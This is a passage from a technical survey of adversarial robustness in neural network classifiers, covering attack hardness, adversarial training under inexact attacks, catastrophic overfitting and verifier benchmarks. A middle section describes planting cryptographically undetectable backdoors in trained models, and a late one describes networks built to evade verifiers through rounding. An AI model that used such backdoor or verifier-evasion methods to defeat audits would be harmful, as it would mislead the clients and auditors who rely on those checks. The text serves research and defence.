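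An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature, and then only has to change the input enough to fool the old classifier and change the short signature. An efficient attacker can cause almost no errors beyond those the old classifier already makes on clean data. In a second construction, the classifier must always give a label, and the label depends on whether the input contains a valid signature. Its error rate is almost zero against efficient attackers and at least 1/2 against attackers with unlimited time.

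Unlike ordinary photographs, the data in these problems carry signatures. A camera could sign its images, but with a standard signature scheme the classifier would also reject a photograph that someone had merely compressed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification allow this kind of protection.

They measure perturbations by the number of changed coordinates, but ReLU networks and boxes allow a similar effect. The following construction is the author's own. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute on strings of zeros and ones but infeasible to invert for a random string s. ReLU networks can reproduce the steps of such a computation exactly, with 1 − a for "not a" and max(0, a + b − 1) for "a and b". So there is a network h with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 at a corner x of the unit box if f(x) = f(s), and 0 at every other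 corner. Let the margin be

$$m(x) = h(x) - \tfrac12 - K\sum_i d_i$$

where dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and K is at least 1 and large enough that h never changes by more than K times the sum of the coordinates' changes. Rounding a point to the nearest corner removes the whole penalty and lowers h by no more than that, so it never lowers the margin. A positive margin anywhere in the box therefore yields, after rounding, a string that f maps to f(s).

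If there are at least two inputs, the centre of the box has a negative margin, so the classifier labels it correctly. An adversarial perturbation exists, because s is one. If f is one-way, PGD and every other efficient attack find such a perturbation with only negligible probability. Efficient attackers therefore almost never find what the training attack missed, but these networks are still not robust, because whoever chose s already has an adversarial perturbation.

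For some data, hardness can't protect the defender. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, assume that an input's n coordinates are statistically independent. If the classifier errs on a constant fraction of clean inputs, a polynomial-time attack causes almost every input to be misclassified by changing on the order of √n coordinates. The attack only needs to query the classifier, the correct labelling and a source of fresh inputs.

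In high dimension, almost every input lies close to any set that contains a constant fraction of all inputs. Take 10,000 fair coin flips and suppose the classifier errs when there are more than 5,050 heads, which happens about 16% of the time. Almost every sequence has at least 4,850 heads, so changing about 200 tails to heads, or 2% of the flips, is enough to cause an error. The choice of flips is obvious in this example, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show how to find suitable changes efficiently for any such set of errors, using a technique adapted from attacks on coin-tossing protocols.

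Their theorem assumes that an example's coordinates are independent. It does not contradict the result of Garg and colleagues, because a signature depends on the message and so the coordinates of a signed example are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent either, and the theorem does not cover small changes to every coordinate at once. Neither theorem applies to images with perturbations confined to a box.

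Polynomial time is also a coarse limit, since attackers and defenders have fixed amounts of compute. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, measure compute by the number of gates in a circuit. They prove that for every classification task that defenders can learn with roughly √S gates, there is an attack of size about S that fools every defender smaller than about √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker smaller than about √S, or both.

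The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders, in which one side has a mixed strategy that does well against every opponent. A nearly optimal mixture needs only about as many members as an opponent has gates, so its total size is roughly the square of the opponent's.

The result does not transfer directly to boxes, because the theorem lets the attacker submit any input, not only a small perturbation, and lets the defender flag suspicious inputs. The theorem also does not determine which alternative holds for a task such as image recognition. Gluch and colleagues distinguish between having some defender that withstands each attack, possibly a different one each time, and having one defender that withstands all attacks. Only the second is a real defence, and the absence of a single attack that beats all defenders guarantees only the first. This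 distinction matters for adversarial training because a network trained against PGD was fitted to one attack, and withstanding that attack does not make it a defence against all attacks.

A defender can also do computation after the input arrives. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method attacks each input and does not approve it if a differently classified point lies within ε. If an attacker has moved an input x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different label, then x lies within ε of x′, so an exact attack from x′ finds a change of label and exposes the manipulation. An attacker who may go further than ε has to find a misclassified point with no differently classified point within ε, which is a harder kind of problem in the worst case than NP-complete ones.

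This requires the defender to solve an NP-hard search problem for every input. If PGD replaces the exact attack, the method accepts any manipulated input for which PGD fails to find a perturbation back to the original class, so its guarantee again depends on how close PGD comes to the optimum.

### Perturbations that require a secret key

Hardness can also work against the people who rely on a classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly changing that input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. For certain networks with one hidden layer, this holds even if the client inspects all the weights.

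If the honest training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, the client could thus receive one that passes every efficient test of robustness even though every input has an adversarial perturbation. PGD is one such test, and if it succeeded noticeably more often on the tampered classifier than on the honest one, it could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. An auditor who runs PGD on such a classifier and finds no adversarial perturbations therefore has no evidence about whether hidden ones exist.

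The theorem concerns deliberate tampering and does not show that ordinary training creates such perturbations. An undetectable key also does not always give its holder an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what attackers without the key can find. In one of the earlier constructions, such attackers can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

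Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the key's holder has an advantage in a class of deep networks, but for a different kind of adversarial example. Each example is a pair of distinct inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. The networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close as those of pairs found with the key.

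Such pairs also exist when nobody has planted anything, and no efficient algorithm finds them then either. So a network can have failures that nobody designed and no efficient search can find. The theorem doesn't cover small perturbations that change a label, and it depends on the first layer staying random, whereas adversarial training normally adjusts every layer.

### Finding a robust classifier is a different problem

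Researchers have also proved hardness results for the defender's task of learning a robust classifier. These are easy to confuse with hardness results for the inner maximization, but neither kind implies the other.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) consider four explanations for why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They construct a task where computation is the obstacle. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine one, but any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient-based training does, needs exponentially many steps to learn it. If the classifier doesn't have to be robust, a simple linear one solves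 the task.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) extends this to all polynomial-time learners under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task is to distinguish random strings from the output of a generator, which looks random to anyone who does not know the two prime factors of a large number. Given the factors, an efficient classifier can tolerate perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. An extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but a classifier that relies on this coordinate fails when an attacker changes it.

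Finding that attack requires no search. If the cryptographic assumption holds, adversarial training would not find a robust classifier of this kind in polynomial time, even if it used the exact worst-case perturbation at every step.

Marro and Lombardi reach a similar conclusion in the worst case. A network can be made robust on a given input if some choice of weights makes every perturbation harmless. They prove that deciding whether such weights exist is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if every NP question could be answered in a single step. Most complexity theorists believe that this class is larger than NP. If they are right, even a perfect attack that took a single step would not make robust training easy for every network.

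Robust learning and finding adversarial examples can also both be hard for the same task. Garg and colleagues add signatures to a task in which robust learning is infeasible. Every polynomial-time learner then produces a classifier that has adversarial examples for almost all inputs, but there is one classifier for the same task whose adversarial examples are infeasible for efficient attackers to find.

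## What happens to training when the inner maximum is only approximated?

For each example, adversarial training runs an attack to find a perturbation, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed input, and moves the weights a small step against that gradient. If the attack finds the exact maximum, a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s justifies this step under certain conditions. If the attack misses the maximum, the step can raise the worst-case loss, and training can settle on weights that make the attack fail but leave the model vulnerable to perturbations the attack doesn't find.

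### The gradient at the worst perturbation

For one example, let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the threat set. Changing the weights changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and it can also move the worst perturbation elsewhere. By Danskin's theorem, this movement has no effect on the gradient if the maximizer δ* is unique:

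$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights and that its gradient varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation.

The formula holds for a linear classifier, whose worst-case margin is w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is zero, the derivative of this margin with respect to w is x + ε·sign(w), which is the perturbed input. The ordinary margin has the same derivative at that input. If a weight is zero, changing its input coordinate does not affect the margin, so the maximizer is no longer unique, and the l1 norm has a kink.

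For tied maximizers, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The maximum runs over all the tied perturbations. If the loss rises along h at even one of them, the worst-case loss rises too.

### Several worst perturbations

Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary from the theorem: a small step against the gradient at any single maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. One of them, Volkan Cevher, teaches a one-dimensional version (Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*), where the worst-case loss is

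$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so a step of size α moves θ to −α, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to α.

The corollary's proof shows that the slope along the gradient is positive and concludes that the slope in the opposite direction is negative. That inference is valid when the maximizer is unique, but it fails at a kink, where the loss can rise in both directions.

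In Cevher's example, θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. In the following example, constructed for this report, some steps do help. A linear classifier has two weights and the clean input (1, 0), and the attacker may change only the second coordinate, by up to 2. The worst-case margin is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At the weights (1, 0) this is 1, and all perturbations give the same margin. If the attack returns +2, the gradient of the margin is (1, 2), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (0.9, −0.2), where the worst-case margin is 1.3. A smaller step also fails, because a step of size η raises the worst-case margin by 3η. The perturbation −2 gives the gradient (1, −2) and the same rise. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of size 0.1 against this average lowers the worst-case margin to 0.9.

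Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction. As described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method finds several adversarial examples for the same input and chooses the weighted average of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a common layer that rescales hidden values. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and they had no theoretical explanation for this.

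Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice, and the two-weight example suggests one reason. After the bad step to (0.9, −0.2), the worst perturbation is −2 and is unique. A step against the gradient at that perturbation leads to (0.8, 0), where the worst-case margin is 0.8. Two steps against the averaged gradient end at the same point. If the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, descent with suitably shrinking steps still reaches the minimum despite such zigzags. But the loss of a network with hidden units is usually not convex in its weights.

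Near ties have the same effect as exact ties on steps of ordinary size. At the weights (1, 0.01), the worst perturbation is unique and Danskin's formula applies, yet any step longer than about 0.013 raises the worst-case margin. Training also tends to produce ties, since lowering the highest of several losses eventually makes it equal to the next highest. On real networks, Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima PGD reached for one image had similar losses, which is close to a tie, even though they lay about as far apart as random points in the box.

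### When the attack stops at a lower maximum

A suboptimal perturbation can give a zero gradient, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that training then cannot proceed. Suppose the loss is max(0, θx′), the attacker chooses x′ between −1 and 1, and θ = 1. The loss is highest at x′ = 1, where its gradient with respect to θ is 1. For every negative x′ the loss is zero, so a gradient-based attack that starts there does not move, and the gradient for training is also zero.

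The gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1 and that two perturbations matter, A with loss 1 + θ and B with loss 2 − 2θ. At θ = 0, B is worse, with a loss of 2, but the attack always finds A. Training therefore lowers θ to −1, which reduces A's loss to 0 but raises B's to 4. An exact attack would have led training to θ = 1/3, where both losses are 4/3.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that each one is still the global maximum within some smaller part of the threat set, so Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that part. This justifies the claim that training lowers the loss at the perturbations PGD finds, but it gives no guarantee about the rest of the threat set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly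 apply to inexact attacks, and relies on the good empirical results of adversarial training.

### When a small error stays small

Sinha and colleagues proved that inexact attacks do limited harm if the attacker's penalized problem is strongly concave. Let F be the average over the data of the highest penalized loss, and let e be the largest amount by which the attack may fall short of that highest value. Their Theorem 2 bounds the average squared gradient of F over T training steps:

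$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2C^2}{\gamma-\Lambda}\,e$$

As before, γ is the multiplier on the distance penalty, and Λ bounds the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. C bounds how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input changes. In the other term, σ² bounds the variance from sampling the data, L_φ bounds the curvature of the penalized loss with respect to the weights, and Δ_F is at least the difference between the starting value of F and its lowest value.

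The term with e comes from two short steps. Strong concavity means that the objective falls off at least quadratically away from its single maximum, so a perturbation whose value is within e of the highest lies within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2e}{\gamma-\Lambda}}$$

of the best one. Multiplying this distance by C bounds the error in the training gradient, and squaring the product gives the term in the theorem. With C = 1, γ − Λ = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the term is 0.04.

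Running a hundred times as many training steps divides the square-root term by ten but leaves the 0.04 unchanged. Only a more accurate attack reduces the 0.04, and under strong concavity the added accuracy takes little computation. The theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where the gradient of F is small, but that point may not have the lowest loss.

Without strong concavity, a perturbation can come close to the maximum and still give a gradient that is far from correct. In the two-weight example with θ₂ = 0.001, the perturbations +2 and −2 differ in margin by only 0.004, but the margin's gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Measuring how close an attack comes to the exact maximum therefore does not show whether its gradients move the weights in the right direction.

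### Training against an attack changes how well it works

The loss that an attack reaches, A(θ), equals the worst-case loss minus a gap:

$$A(\theta) = \phi(\theta) - G(\theta), \qquad G(\theta)\ge 0$$

Adversarial training lowers A by lowering φ, which makes the network more robust, or by raising G, which makes the attack less effective. The training loss is the same in both cases. Because training searches for weights with low A, an attack can have a small gap on most networks but a large one on networks trained against it.

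A network with one input shows how easily this can happen with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full step from the clean input. Let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and compare two margins:

$$m_1(\delta) = 1 - 4\,|\delta - 0.5|, \qquad m_2(\delta) = -1.5 + 0.5\,\delta$$

Both m₁ and m₂ increase at δ = 0, so FGSM steps to δ = 1, where each margin is −1 and the cross-entropy is 0.31. This is the exact maximum for m₂, but m₁ reaches +1 at δ = 0.5, where the network misclassifies the input with a loss of 1.31. Because FGSM gives both networks the same loss, training against it does not favor the robust one. NP-hardness does not cause this failure, since m₁ is concave and PGD with small steps finds its peak.

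For the same reason, a falling training loss is weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues took the steady fall of the loss against PGD as a sign that they were solving the original min-max problem, but the loss could also fall because the attack was getting worse at finding high-loss perturbations. Their tests with longer runs and other attacks are better evidence, because training did not optimize against those.

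### Catastrophic overfitting

The selection effect is easy to see in networks trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and tested each version at a radius of 8 out of 255:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

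The FGSM-trained network is almost perfectly robust to FGSM, but it does worse against PGD than the network with no adversarial training. It also classifies FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in 2016. A single-step attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

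Starting FGSM from a slightly perturbed image did not expose the problem, since accuracy was still 95.0%. But FGSM perturbations computed on a separate, ordinarily trained network reduced accuracy to 53.7%. The box contained many harmful perturbations that a single step could have reached, but the network's own gradient no longer pointed towards them.

Wong, Rice and Kolter named the collapse catastrophic overfitting in their 2020 paper *Fast is better than free*. They showed that FGSM training from random starting points can come close to PGD training with a fraction of the computation. In some runs, however, accuracy against PGD rose at first and then abruptly fell to zero, even on the training images. Cevher presents CIFAR-10 results in which the accuracy of FGSM training against ten-step PGD fell from 42.64% at the best checkpoint to 1.49% at the last. Accuracy against FGSM barely changed,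 from 94.26% to 94.22%, so someone who monitored only the training attack would not have noticed the drop.

The collapse is more likely at large radii. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small radii the loss is often close to linear in the box, in which case FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion linked the collapse to a breakdown of this linearity. In collapsed networks, the gradient at the clean image has little relation to the gradient at a random nearby point. They proposed adding a term to the training loss that keeps the two gradients aligned, which penalizes m₁ but not m₂.

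PGD training is much more stable, though in Cevher's results its accuracy against ten steps of PGD fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last. These accuracies are on test images, so ordinary overfitting to the training images may explain much of the decline. The attack's objective, cross-entropy, may be another cause. Suppose one perturbation gives the right class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, while another gives the right class 0.26 and three wrong classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The second has the higher cross-entropy, 1.35 against 0.71, but the network still classifies the image correctly. Even an exact maximizer of cross-entropy would therefore choose the second perturbation and miss the one that causes an error.

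In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) give the attack and the training separate objectives. The attack maximizes the margin for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy at that perturbation. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks per image. With ten steps per attack, accuracy against PGD was 45.67% at the best checkpoint, slightly lower than with PGD training, but it barely fell by the last checkpoint (45.39%). Against APGD, a stronger attack that adapts its step size, the advantage over PGD training at the last checkpoint was small (44.12% compared with 42.62%).

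### Weights that withstand every perturbation

Even with a perfect attack, choosing weights that make a network robust on a single input can remain hard, by the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness theorem of Marro and Lombardi. The difficulty comes from the order of "there is" and "for all":

- Attacking: is there a perturbation that makes the network err?
- Verifying: does the network withstand every perturbation?
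- Robust training: are there weights with which the network withstands every perturbation?

Unlike a successful attack, a choice of robust weights is hard to check, because checking it means verifying the network.

The defender also must choose before the attacker. Suppose each picks 0 or 1, and the defender wins if the two numbers differ. The defender has a winning reply to each of the attacker's choices, but no choice that wins against both. Training that responds only to the latest attack would switch the defender's choice between 0 and 1 forever.

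The theorem does not show that ordinary training is this hard. If every weight is free, it is trivial to make a network robust on one input by setting the last layer's weights to zero and giving the right class the largest bias, so that the network predicts that class everywhere. Hard instances therefore need restrictions that exclude such solutions, and ordinary training has few of these. Ordinary training is difficult because the same weights must classify many different inputs correctly. It aims for a low average loss and does not have to decide whether perfectly robust weights exist. The theorem involves no training data and gives no estimate of how often gradient descent fails on images.

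### Training on an upper bound

Certified training avoids the selection effect by minimizing a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training can lower this bound by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter, and either way a low bound guarantees robustness on the training example. The computation is also easier to analyse, because the gradient does not depend on an unknown maximizer.

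Training on a loose bound penalizes networks that are already robust. In the earlier example with the margin |δ| − 1.5, the exact maximum was −0.5, but interval arithmetic gave +0.5. Training on the interval bound would therefore change this network as if it were vulnerable. Halving the output weights of the two hidden units lowers the bound to −0.5, but it also halves the network's response to its input. A network may need that response to tell similar images apart.

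The loss of accuracy was large on CIFAR-10. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reported a network trained with a combination of interval arithmetic and a tighter linear relaxation. It classified about 46% of clean test images correctly and provably withstood every perturbation of radius 8/255 on about 33%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and withstood 20 steps of PGD on 45.8%. That 45.8% is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, whereas the 33% is a guaranteed minimum.

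## How close do gradient attacks come to the exact maximum on trained networks?

The best-known evidence that PGD nearly solves the inner maximization is that repeated runs reach similar losses. Using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses always fell into a narrow range without outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

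The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box and at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD thus seems to find many separate peaks of almost the same height. Checking whether the box also contains a much higher peak requires the exact maximum, and complete verifiers have given exact answers only for some networks.

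### What agreement between restarts can show

If a share p of the starting points in the box lead to a higher peak, all 100,000 runs miss them with probability (1 − p)^100,000. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003%, so the runs would probably have found any higher peak reachable from more than that share of the box.

In high dimension, however, a region that looks large can have a tiny share of the volume. Suppose a gradient attack reaches a higher peak from every start within a smaller box that spans 98% of each pixel's range. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this box has 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about 1.3 parts in 10 million, so 100,000 random starts have about a 99% chance of all missing it. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the box's share is about 10⁻²⁷.

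Restarts also do not give an upper bound on the maximum, as the network with 100 copies showed. Five images are too few to reveal exceptions. If PGD fell far short on one image in ten, a sample of five would contain no such image 59% of the time.

### Exact answers on small networks

Because a complete verifier finds a violation whenever one exists, comparing its answers with those of an attack measures what the attack missed.

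Carlini and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 on an MNIST network with 24 hidden units per layer and an accuracy of 97%. For ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the network output that digit. Their attack was the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient method that minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. The table gives the distances for searches that the verifier completed, measured by the largest change to any pixel and exact to within 0.001:

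| Training | Completed searches | Attack's average distance | Exact average distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The last column averages the percentages of the individual searches, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two averages. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks are nearly optimal and took this as support for the conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD.

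In many searches the gap was larger than the average, with the smallest perturbation 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. Taking random steps before running gradient descent helped little. Starting with a small step towards the smallest perturbation was enough for gradient descent to find it, but an attacker can't choose that step without already knowing the perturbation.

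If an image's distances exactly matched the averages for the adversarially trained network, the attack would find no adversarial example at ε = 0.2, although one would exist at a distance of 0.193.

The experiment also provides some evidence that adversarial training makes networks more robust, rather than only making attacks fail. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the exact distance rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165, although it fell in 7 of them, by 12.8% on average. The attack's gap was about the same on both networks. But Carlini and colleagues trained against PGD and measured a different attack, so they did not test whether PGD's gap had grown during training.

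Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with a complete verifier on whole test sets. They measured the adversarial error, which is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy. PGD can only underestimate it. In the table below, "certified" means the network was trained on Wong and Kolter's upper bound. A range in the "Verifier" column means some images remained undecided after 20 minutes each. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, leaves out images that the network misclassifies without perturbation.

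| Data and ε | Training | ReLUs | PGD | Verifier | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 400 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 4,804 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 4,804 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Certified | 4,804 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 4,804 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Certified | 4,804 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
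| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 48,064 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 6,244 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 107,496 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

Whether PGD looks nearly optimal depends on the measure. On the PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, PGD underestimates the error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, or 71 of the 10,000 test images. But those 71 are an eighth of all the images that a perturbation could flip. At ε = 0.4, PGD underestimates the error rate by almost ten points and misses 43% of the vulnerable images.

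The network with 400 ReLUs is also the only PGD-trained one for which the verifier determined whether each image was vulnerable. On the larger PGD-trained network, PGD may have missed anywhere from 3% to half of the vulnerable images.

Both comparisons are dated, because verifiers have since become much faster. Carlini and colleagues compared distances and Tjeng and colleagues counted changed labels, so neither measured the maximum loss, which is what adversarial training needs. In a count of changed labels, an attack that only just changes the label is a full success, even if another perturbation in the box has a far higher loss. PGD's loss could therefore be far below the exact maximum even where PGD finds every vulnerable image.

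Training also uses a weaker attack than most evaluations do. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, at least 4.2% of the test images withstood the 7-step attack used in training but not a 20-step attack.

### Which perturbations PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable MNIST images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, then ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD almost always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. When the nearest adversarial example is just inside the edge of the box, adversarial inputs probably fill little of the box, and few starting points lead to one.

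At the same distance, PGD also succeeded less often on networks trained to withstand larger perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the box could make it appear robust to PGD. This would be a milder form of the failure seen in catastrophic overfitting, and an evaluator who ran PGD once per image would miss much of it.

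An attacker can also search over the on-or-off patterns of the hidden units instead of following the gradient. Each pattern defines a region of inputs where the network is linear, so the attacker can solve an easy linear problem there and then move to another region, even if the objective gets worse along the way. Croce and Hein (2018) optimized directly over these regions in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Their attack beat the Carlini-Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. It doesn't establish the exact minimum, so the true gap may be larger.

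Stronger gradient attacks have not closed the gap. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) tested AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that includes an improved PGD, on 40 images for each of three MNIST networks. For each image, the researchers started from the size of AutoAttack's perturbation and used a verifier to search for one 2% smaller. They repeated this until the verifier proved that none existed or 30 minutes had passed.

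The verifier found a smaller perturbation than AutoAttack did in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The reduction averaged 26.3%, with a median of 22% and a maximum of 58%. AutoAttack may have missed more than this, because the verifier searched only for perturbations to the same wrong class and some of its searches ran out of time.

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built an attack from branch and bound, a method that verifiers use. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and discards those that a bound rules out. An attacker can stop before settling every case, since a single adversarial perturbation is enough.

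### What verifiers could settle by 2025

Exact methods have become much faster. In 2017, verifying properties of the 45 collision avoidance networks, with 300 hidden units each, took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the field's annual competition in 2025, three tools settled all 186 of these problems with a limit of about two minutes each, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

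The main track of the 2025 competition had 2,699 instances in 16 benchmarks. Each instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to check and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,493 instances (55.3%), found a violation in 1,082 (40.1%) and left 124 undecided (4.6%).

The low share of undecided instances owes much to small networks. Sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units account for 1,080 of the instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Of the 124 it left undecided, 96 came from two benchmarks of image classifiers. The table gives its results on these and on two benchmarks from the competition's second track:

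| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A tool may find a violation with a fast attack before it attempts a proof, so the violations in this table are not a count of PGD's misses. The shares also depend on which instances the organizers admitted. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that a quick relaxation could certify, so the undecided share would be lower on the full test sets.

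The vision transformer benchmark comes closest to a test of PGD. Its designers trained two small networks mainly with PGD, then attacked the test images at ε = 1/255 with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial example and every image that a quick relaxation could certify, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

On these 200 images, α,β-CROWN found no adversarial example that PGD had missed, and it proved 125 of the images robust. It reached its limit of 100 seconds per image on the other 75, so PGD may have missed adversarial examples for some or all of those. This is good evidence that PGD with many restarts misses little on such networks. But the networks have only two or three layers, and the radius is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

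Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 instances with violations deliberately hidden from attacks such as PGD. α,β-CROWN, whose team also built the benchmark, found all 50. An exact method can therefore find violations in networks built to defeat gradient attacks, but results on such networks don't measure how often ordinary training hides violations from these attacks.

The trained CIFAR-100 classifiers were harder in practice than the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. One benchmark contained 100 of the 3-SAT networks, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of them. A formula with 100 variables can still be small enough for an exact method. SobolBox, which samples inputs and improves the best ones by local search, found valid violations for only 10 of the 50 satisfiable formulas.

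The answers that tools report are not always exact. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be wrong. For large networks, NNV can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On SoundnessBench, the official results list 12 instances as proved by one tool and 18 by another, although all 50 contain violations.

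Rounding creates a further problem because verifiers usually analyze a mathematical description of a network, while the deployed network runs in limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes an MNIST network with hidden components that react to rounding. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. State-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the environments where such networks might run. These networks were built to deceive, but Kaulen and colleagues also found violations in the competition that occurred on one kind of hardware and disappeared on another.

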